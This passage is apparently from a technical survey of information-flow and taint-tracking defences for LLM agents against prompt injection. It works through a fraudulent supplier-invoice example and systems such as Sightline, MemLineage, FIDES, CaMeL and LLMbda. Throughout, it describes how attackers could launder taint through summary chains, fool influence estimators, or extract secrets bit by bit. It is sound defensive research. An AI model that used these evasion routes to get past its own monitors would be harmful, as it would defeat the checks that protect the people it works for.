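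PRISM is sound only relative to its categories. If the sorting models classify an e-mail as having left no trace, the taint disappears, even if they are wrong. The models are also slow. *Sightline* reports that each one uses about 10,000 tokens and takes about 13 seconds per placeholder.

Sightline takes 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call. It runs the prompt and the recorded output through the model once and measures how much attention each placeholder receives from the output. In a standard transformer, information moves between positions in the text only through attention, so a placeholder that receives none can't have a first-order effect on the output. But nearly every placeholder receives a little, and the amount is an unreliable sign of use, because text the model doesn't use can receive a lot of attention and text that decides the answer can receive very little. Sightline therefore learns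 from labelled examples which patterns indicate real use. It then sets its cut-off so that it misses no more than a chosen share of true flows.

The researchers tested Sightline on 19,672 pairs of placeholders and outputs from software projects it hadn't seen in training. With the limit set at 1%, it missed about 1% of true flows and removed between 43.9% and 65.6% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. But only 12–14% of placeholders had not reached the output, so Sightline cleared roughly 5–9% of all placeholders. Most of the taint came from data that had been used, so no estimate of influence should remove it.

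Sightline's 1% miss rate is an average, and it holds only if new calls resemble the ones used to set the cut-off. A fraudster who writes an e-mail to fool Sightline breaks that assumption. Misses also accumulate, so even if the rate held at every step, a value that passed through ten calls could lose its taint up to 10% of the time. In the researchers' own test with an agent, Sightline removed about half of the unnecessary labels, and no attack got past the policy.

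### Reconstructing influence afterwards

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which looks for influence after the agent has finished. It reads the log of a run and builds a graph of where each piece of data went, including data that the agent stored and retrieved days later. For each consequential action, NeuroTaint first checks whether the arguments contain text from an outside source, word for word or with a similar meaning. If they don't, it checks whether the agent would still have taken the action if that source had contained neutral text.

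The counterfactual question can catch an attack that leaves no text behind. In one test, a poisoned search result told an agent to submit its findings to an outside address before running any code. The agent then called a different tool from the one it would normally have used. Asking what would have happened without the search result explains the change, which comparing texts wouldn't do.

On a benchmark of 400 scenarios that Cai and colleagues built, NeuroTaint had an F1 score of 0.928 and FIDES had 0.522. The comparison favours NeuroTaint because FIDES is meant to stop any action that untrusted data might have influenced, so a block can be correct under its rules and still count as a false alarm on this benchmark. Cai and colleagues also assume that FIDES loses its labels between sessions, which a memory store that kept labels would prevent.

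NeuroTaint adds about a quarter of a second per unit of execution. It can help an investigator find out which e-mail led to a payment, but by then the money has gone. Its answers can also be wrong when two sources carry the same message. If a fraudster sends a false account number in two e-mails, removing either one leaves the payment unchanged, so a test that removes one source at a time may find that neither influenced it. The Sightline paper measured this problem in a simpler setting with duplicated content. Removing one passage at a time scored between 54 and 69 on a scale where 50 is chance, while Sightline scored at least 99.

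### The fifth summary

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) uses influence estimates to decide which labels a stored memory inherits. When an assistant writes a new memory, MemLineage gives each earlier memory in the context a weight between 0 and 1, estimating how much it influenced the new one. The new memory takes the most restricted label among the earlier memories whose weight is above a threshold, τ. If no weight is above τ, the new memory is trusted.

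Suppose the assistant saves a note about the fraudster's e-mail and later replaces it with a summary of the note, then a summary of that summary, and so on. In one of Ouyang and Hou's tests, the first link has a weight of 0.9, and each later link is weaker by a factor of 0.7. The weight of link k is therefore 0.9 × 0.7ᵏ⁻¹. With a threshold of 0.30, the labels are:

| Summary | Weight of its link to the previous text | Label |
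| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.90 | untrusted |
| 2 | 0.63 | untrusted |
| 3 | 0.44 | untrusted |
| 4 | 0.31 | untrusted |
| 5 | 0.22 | trusted |

The system recorded every step, but the taint is gone at the fifth summary, even though the false account number may have passed through all five unchanged.

The join never lets a label fall along a chain, because the order of labels is transitive, but the threshold drops the taint at any link whose measured influence is too low. The fraudster's number then has a trusted label, which it could not have received if the assistant had copied it straight from the e-mail. Denning's consistency requirement forbids such a policy, which bans a direct flow but permits the same flow in several steps. Ouyang and Hou's theorem guarantees that taint persists only for chains in which every link is above the threshold.

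A lower threshold only delays the problem. Any value below 0.216 still marks the fifth summary as tainted, and Ouyang and Hou advise 0.10 or less for chains of that length. But at 0.10, the eighth summary is no longer marked as tainted, because its weight is 0.07. If the weights keep shrinking, every threshold above zero eventually fails, just as adding enough clean sentences will bring an average label below any limit.

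The weights in this test came from a script, so the test doesn't show how quickly a real model's estimates would fall. In one version of MemLineage, a second language model assigns the weights, and an attacker might manipulate it into assigning low ones. Ouyang and Hou pass the text to this model as quoted data to make that harder, but accept that some risk remains.

The strictest setting gives a weight of 1 to everything the assistant retrieved, which turns the rule back into the join. Ouyang and Hou used this setting for their main result, in which MemLineage stopped all three kinds of scripted attack. That result therefore supports keeping labels in memory, but it is not evidence for estimating influence. The drawback of this setting is over-tainting, as with Kairos's rule for stored notes.

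Another option is to keep the estimates but treat a memory as untrusted when no link is strong enough. Ouyang and Hou expect this to cause more false alarms, and Louck's similar default did block legitimate actions with unclear histories.

In a small AgentDojo test, MemLineage stopped all six attacks when it refused suspicious payments, but the agent completed only four of the six tasks. When MemLineage could replace the attacker's account or amount with one from a trusted bill, the agent completed five.

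### Graded labels and accumulated risk

A threshold can also fail when several weak influences combine. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent about to send an outside service text based on two messages. A classifier gives the first message a 45% chance of containing confidential company information and the second a 25% chance. With a limit of 50% for each message, both pass and the agent sends the text.

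The policy should apply its limit to the chance that at least one of the two inputs is confidential. Their individual chances are 45% and 25%. If the inputs are independent, the combined chance is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or about 59%. If they are never both confidential, it is 45% + 25% = 70%. Both figures are over the limit.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues keep the probabilities throughout the run and compare only the final risk with a limit. They calculate an upper bound on the risk that holds however the classifier's errors are related, because a classifier that misjudges one message may well misjudge the next. The exact calculation grows exponentially, so they use a faster approximation that can overestimate the risk but never underestimate it.

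This avoids the error in MemLineage's threshold, which ignores weak links however many there are, but label creep returns because the risks add up. Ten messages with a 5% risk each give an upper bound of 50% on the run's risk. The method also assumes that attackers can't affect how often the classifier is wrong. That may be reasonable for a tool that checks the company's own files for personal data, but it is much harder to defend for a classifier that reads the fraudster's e-mail.

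### Where an estimate is safe to use

The case for estimating influence is that exact labels can work badly. In the FIDES tests, label checks stopped the basic agent from completing more than half of the banking tasks it could otherwise complete. A company might switch such checks off, or its employees might approve requests without reading them. An estimate that missed 1% of true flows could then leave the company safer than an exact rule that nobody followed.

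The estimates are least reliable, however, when someone is trying to fool them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that designers should treat the model in an agent as an untrusted component. It counts the code that assigns and combines labels among the parts that must work correctly. A second model whose influence estimates determine labels would also have to work correctly, even though it reads the same hostile text as the agent's model. The paper lists separating the information from different sources inside a model as an open research problem.

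Siddiqui and colleagues' design avoids this dilemma because it uses the estimate only to choose what to leave out. They note that other estimates of influence could replace theirs. Sightline, for example, could find the e-mails that probably had no effect, and the assistant could then answer again without them. If Sightline were wrong, the answer might be worse, but its label would still be correct. Costa and colleagues say that FIDES could support this kind of regeneration, though they left it out for simplicity.

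In the ten-step run, regeneration could avoid the approvals for the payment, the room and the paper, because the employee's request and the company's records contain everything those actions need. It can't avoid the approval for the phone number, which appears only in the e-mail. Someone with the authority to lower the number's label must do so before the assistant can put it in the supplier record as trusted data.

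## Removing taint deliberately

If a company could never lower a label, it couldn't pay a new supplier automatically, since account details nearly always come from outside. Northfield may also have really changed banks. Someone has to endorse the new account number before the assistant can use it without asking. Endorsement and declassification, the equivalent step for secrets, are both forms of downgrading.

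Endorsement and laundering both put a trusted label on data from outside. Unlike laundering, endorsement is an explicit step, someone with the authority to lower the label has agreed to it, and whoever supplied the data can't control it. The last condition is easy to break by accident. Suppose a finance clerk checks the invoice by calling the phone number printed on it. The clerk has the authority and acts deliberately, but the fraudster answers the phone. Calling the number in the supplier record avoids this.

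### Pattern matches and certified procedures

Programs usually remove taint with a sanitiser, which is code that checks untrusted data or rewrites it in a harmless form. In Perl's taint mode, the approved method is a pattern match. The programmer puts part of the pattern in brackets, and Perl treats the text that matches this part as clean. This line accepts a German account number, which consists of the letters DE and 20 digits:

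```
if ($account =~ /^(DE[0-9]{20})$/) { $account = $1; }
```

If the text from the invoice fits the pattern, `$1` holds a clean copy of it. Otherwise, `$account` stays tainted. Perl doesn't check whether the pattern is strict enough, so `(.*)` clears any line of text. However, Perl keeps the taint when a match depends on the computer's language settings, which can determine what counts as a "word character" in a pattern. These settings come from outside the program, so anyone who could change them could otherwise change what the check accepts.

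Clark and Wilson set a stricter standard in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They divide a company's data into constrained items, which the system protects, and unconstrained items, such as what a user types. Only certified procedures may change constrained items. A procedure that accepts unconstrained data must either turn any input into a valid constrained item or reject it. The person who certifies a procedure may not run it.

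Clark and Wilson also recommend having different employees authorise the order, record the delivery, record the invoice and authorise the payment. This makes it hard for one employee to invent a purchase. It wouldn't stop the Northfield fraud unless one of them also checked the account number, because the order, the delivery and the amount are all genuine.

### Safe for the database, unsafe for the payment

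The Perl pattern lets no quotation marks through, so the invoice's account number is safe to put in a database query. Paying that account may still be unsafe, because the fraudster's account number is just as well formed as Northfield's.

The same problem can occur between a web page and a database. Suppose the company's supplier page escapes a visitor's text for display, replacing < and > with codes that a browser shows as ordinary characters. The visitor can no longer insert a script into the page. But the text `x' OR 'a' = 'a`, which made the database return every supplier's balance, contains neither character, so it reaches the database unchanged. Doubling each quotation mark would protect the database but leave a script intact.

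If both sanitisers mark their output as trusted, a developer can easily use the wrong one. A more precise label lists the sinks for which the data is still dangerous. The account number would start with the label {web page, database, payment}. The pattern match would remove the first two, and the payment tool would still refuse the number. The join of two such labels is their union, so combining data can't remove a danger.

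Amir-Mohammadian and Skalka, in *In-Depth Enforcement of Dynamic Integrity Taint Analysis*, describe a flaw of this kind that they found in OpenMRS, open-source software for medical records. OpenMRS rejected scripts in people's names, but it checked the names of visit types only for blank text and unacceptable length. An attacker could therefore save a script as the name of a visit type, and the script could run in the browser of anyone who later opened the list of visit types.

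Because sanitisers are often faulty, Amir-Mohammadian and Skalka give sanitised data a third label, "maybe tainted". Sensitive operations accept this data, but the system logs each use. The log would help the company investigate a payment to the fraudster, though it wouldn't prevent one.

### A sealed-bid auction

An authorised step can still do harm if an attacker influences it. Robust declassification requires that untrusted data must not trigger a release of secrets or affect which secrets the program releases. Costa and colleagues note that FIDES enforces a form of this requirement when its policy allows consequential actions only in a trusted context. Under such a policy, the assistant may still send out confidential data, but a hostile e-mail can't cause it to do so.

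Cecchetti and colleagues added a matching condition for integrity, called transparent endorsement. It allows a program to endorse data only if whoever supplied the data could have read it. A password checker may endorse a visitor's guess, for example, because visitors can read what they type.

In one of their examples, Alice and Bob submit sealed bids to an auctioneer they both trust. Alice's bid carries a label that lets others see it only if she and Bob both agree. The auctioneer endorses the bid, so that nobody can change it alone, and broadcasts it. Bob can't read the bid, but his program can still compute with it, so he adds 1 and submits the result under the same secrecy label. The auctioneer endorses this bid too and reveals both, and Bob wins by the smallest possible margin.

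The auction satisfies robust declassification because both bids were endorsed before the auctioneer revealed them. The mistake was to endorse a number that Bob supplied but couldn't read. If each bid's label instead names only its own bidder, Bob can't pass off a number based on Alice's secret as his own bid.

### Comparing four runs

Noninterference compares two runs of a program, but these conditions need four. Let v₁ and v₂ be two possible secrets, and w₁ and w₂ two possible attacks. Let tᵢⱼ be the record of the run with secret vᵢ and attack wⱼ. Two records are related by ≈P if they contain the same public data, and by ≈T if they contain the same trusted data. Leaving out a technical exception, the conditions are:

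- Robust declassification: if t₁₁ ≈P t₂₁, then t₁₂ ≈P t₂₂.
- Transparent endorsement: if t₁₁ ≈T t₁₂, then t₂₁ ≈T t₂₂.

Under robust declassification, if one attack can't reveal which secret the program holds, no other attack can. Under transparent endorsement, if two attacks produce the same trusted data with one secret, they must also do so with any other. The auction breaks this condition. The table shows the bid that the auctioneer endorses for Bob:

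| | Bob bids 6 | Bob bids one more than Alice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice bids 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Alice bids 8 | 6 | 9 |

The endorsed bids match in the first row but not in the second, so Alice's secret has affected what Bob's choice of attack can achieve.

The exception covers inputs that make a comparison meaningless. For instance, suppose a secret determines which of two attacker-supplied values the program releases. An attacker who supplies the same value twice learns nothing, but that doesn't show the secret is safe from a better attack.

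Nonmalleable information flow requires both conditions. Comparing whole runs would be too strict for programs that endorse some data and declassify other data, because endorsed data is supposed to influence later releases. Cecchetti and colleagues therefore compare the runs up to each downgrade. They apply the robustness condition only if the two attacks have produced the same trusted data up to that point, and the transparency condition only if the two secrets have produced the same public data. They proved that, in a small programming language, every program the type checker accepts satisfies this definition.

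The language also never lets data that is both secret and untrusted become public or trusted. Suppose that, in the Northfield payment, the assistant reads the confidential supplier record together with the fraudster's e-mail, which tells it to use one account if the company owes more than €3,000 and another if it owes less. If someone endorses the resulting account number, the fraudster can learn whether the debt is above €3,000 by seeing which account receives the money. The rule forbids this endorsement. A quarantined model that sees only the e-mail avoids the problem, as long as nothing confidential affected the question it was asked.

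Nonmalleability doesn't guarantee that the account number is correct, however. The fraudster could read the number on the invoice, so endorsing it is transparent even if the number is false. Designers of agents have proposed several ways to decide whether to believe it.

### A yes, a no or a short list

Costa and colleagues let a policy in FIDES accept an untrusted answer if it can carry very little information. The planner sends the quarantined model a query and specifies the type of answer, and the software restricts the model's output to that type. The type becomes part of the answer's label. Types form their own lattice, in which a yes-or-no answer is below a choice from a list, which is below free text.

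In one example, the user wants the assistant to create a calendar event if an e-mail contains a meeting request. The planner reads a yes-or-no answer from the quarantined model. If the answer is yes, a second query extracts the details into a hidden variable for the calendar tool. A hostile e-mail can change the answer, but it can't get an instruction to the planner.

A choice among n options gives an attacker at most log₂ n bits of control. If the company record lists four accounts for Northfield, asking which one the invoice names gives the fraudster 2 bits. That control can be harmless, because all four accounts belong to Northfield. This approach doesn't work for an account number that isn't on the list. A German account number has 18 digits besides its two check digits, so there are up to 10¹⁸ possibilities, or about 60 bits.

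But the number of bits doesn't measure the possible damage. If the employee says to pay the invoice only when it is overdue, a single bit decides whether the company pays €4,200. A short list of options is safe only if the company could accept the one an attacker would choose.

Small answers also add up. An assistant could ask for the account number one digit at a time, with ten options for each digit. Each answer would look harmless, but after 18 questions the fraudster would have chosen the whole number. The type lattice doesn't detect this, because joining a type with itself gives the same type. A policy would need to limit the number of bits across the whole task, not just in each answer.

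Garby and colleagues describe a similar leak in CaMeL. Whether a policy blocks a program can depend on one bit of a secret. Because CaMeL's retry loop runs outside its label tracking, an attacker who could make the loop repeat the test could learn the whole secret one bit at a time.

There is little evidence about how well FIDES's version works in practice, because Costa and colleagues didn't use restricted answers in their AgentDojo tests. Most of the tasks didn't need them.

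### Two sources that agree

Louck's memory monitor, described in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, lets a payment use an untrusted account number if at least two independent trusted sources back that number. Otherwise, the user has to approve the payment.

For the invoice, the sources could be the company's supplier record and a confirmation from Northfield's bank. Neither would support the fraudster's number. If Northfield had really changed banks, the new bank might confirm the account, but the supplier record would still list the old one, so the assistant would have to ask.

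In Louck's tests, removing this route blocked no additional attacks but reduced the share of tasks completed from 96% to 77%. None of the 18 attacks succeeded, whether the system required one, two, three or four sources. But the simulated attackers never had a trusted source on their side, so the tests don't show how many sources a company should require.

The harder problem is deciding which sources are independent. Suppose a clerk copied the fraudster's number into the supplier record last week, and the accounting software imported it overnight. The monitor would find the number in two trusted places, although both copies came from the same e-mail. If two sources each have a 1% chance of being wrong and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is 0.01%. If one copies the other, the chance is still 1%, and requiring more sources doesn't lower it if they are copies too.

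Provenance could reveal some of these cases if the company kept the e-mail's label on the number the clerk copied. But the system normally labels a number typed in by a clerk as trusted, so its link to the e-mail is lost. Louck says the guarantee holds only if the origin labels are correct, and acknowledges that a compromised trusted tool remains a risk.

### Approval for one exact payment

A person can approve the payment without making the account number trusted for other uses. In Louck's design, the approval is a token for one tool, account and amount, with a timestamp and a random number that prevents reuse. Immediately before the payment, the monitor compares these details with the actual call. If a second e-mail has changed the account in the meantime, the approval is void.

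Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, describe a policy language with an even stricter form of approval. The approval applies to particular stored values, not just to their text, so an agent that gets approval to send a summary and then generates an identical one needs a new approval. The monitor uses up the approval before calling the tool, so retrying a failed call also requires a new approval. This can be inconvenient when a bank's server times out, but it prevents an agent from paying an invoice twice on one approval.

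Neither design can make the user look carefully. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues say that their monitor checks whether an approval exists, not whether the reviewer judged correctly. Costa and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue and of attackers who talk users into approving.

The information on the approval screen also matters. A clerk who sees "Pay Northfield Paper €4,200 to the account ending 0417" recognises the name and amount but is unlikely to know the supplier's account number by heart. The clerk has a much better chance of catching the fraud if the screen also shows that the number came from an e-mail and differs from the one on record. The system needs labels to provide that warning. Labels also reduce the number of approval requests, as PRUDENTIA's results showed, so people should be able to give each one more attention.

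### Declared sanitising operations

In Agenra, a developer can declare that an operation changes a label. In the main example, an agent may send the public fields of a private report to Alice once. The developer declares an operation called `Sanitize`, which selects the approved fields and marks the result public. The monitor doesn't check that `Sanitize` selects the right fields. As Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues note, changing a label doesn't remove secret content.

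The policy must also specify which data the operation may process. A rule that the message must be public would let the agent send Alice any public text. A stricter rule requires the message to come from `Sanitize`, but the agent could then sanitise a text supplied by the attacker and send that as its only permitted message. Also requiring the input to `Sanitize` to come from reading the report prevents this, while still allowing all six legitimate orders in which the agent could carry out the steps.

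An operation that extracts the account number from the invoice, checks its format and marks it trusted would mark the fraudster's number trusted as long as it was correctly formatted. Running the operation only on invoices wouldn't help, because the fraudster's number is on an invoice.

In the report example, the monitor instead accepts Alice's address only if it comes from a designated directory. That approach works better for payments. If the payment tool accepts only the account in the supplier record, the assistant never has to endorse the number on the invoice. Whoever updates the record decides which account to trust. But if the directory is compromised, the monitor will accept a wrong address from it.

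### The endorse construct

LLMbda makes endorsement a visible command, so a reviewer can search a program for every place where it raises trust. The command takes a new label and a value. If i is the integrity part of the new label and s is the confidentiality part of the value's old label, the result has the label

pc ⊔ ⟨i, s⟩.

Endorsing data can change only its integrity, because s comes from the old label. The program-counter label pc also limits endorsement, because if untrusted data influenced the decision to endorse, pc is untrusted. The result is then untrusted too, so the command has no effect.

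Garby and colleagues proved that endorsement doesn't weaken their noninterference guarantee for secrets. Secrets can't affect public results, except through whether the program finishes, no matter how much the program endorses or which untrusted inputs an attacker chooses. In the auction, Bob's trick needed a declassification after the endorsement, so a program that only endorsed would never have revealed the bids.

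There is no comparable guarantee for integrity, since the command's purpose is to weaken it. Garby and colleagues suggest two ways to limit the damage but haven't formally characterised what either achieves. One allows endorsement only for values on a fixed list, which excludes account numbers. The other prevents chains of endorsements. If a program endorses an e-mail by mistake and a model then writes code based on it, that code runs as trusted and can endorse other things. Code written by a model can therefore use only a restricted version of the command, which marks each value it endorses and rejects any value that already has the mark.

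The restriction on chains would not have prevented the two successful attacks on Randori, because the plan endorsed the file's contents only once. Garby and colleagues argue that in such cases the authority comes from the user, who asked the agent to pay the bill described in a file and so chose to trust the file. This describes the request fairly, but the user probably didn't expect that someone else could replace the file.

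### Why a model can't clear its own output

It may seem easier to let the model decide. It has read the e-mail and can often spot a suspicious one, so the assistant could ask it whether the account number is genuine:

```
genuine := ask_quarantined("Is this account number genuine?", email)
if genuine then account := endorse(trusted, account)
```

But the model's answer is computed from the e-mail, so it is as untrusted as the account number. A fraudster can write that finance has already confirmed the new account, or add text that makes the model answer yes for some other reason. In LLMbda, the program's branch runs under an untrusted program-counter label, so the endorsed number is still untrusted. Asking a second model doesn't change this if it reads the same e-mail.

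Perl's pattern match also examines tainted data before clearing it, but a programmer can work out in advance exactly which strings the pattern accepts and decide to trust all of them. The attacker can then choose only among strings the programmer has already accepted. Garby and colleagues use the same idea for their fixed list. The program always endorses a copy of the value before comparing the copy with the list, so the untrusted value never affects whether the endorsement takes place. If the value isn't on the list, the program discards the copy and continues with the untrusted original.

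Nobody can list the e-mails that would make a language model answer yes. A company can still decide in advance to act on the model's yes or no, as FIDES permits, but it should assume that the fraudster chooses the answer. That may be acceptable when the answer only determines which folder the invoice goes into, but not when a yes would make the fraudster's account number trusted.
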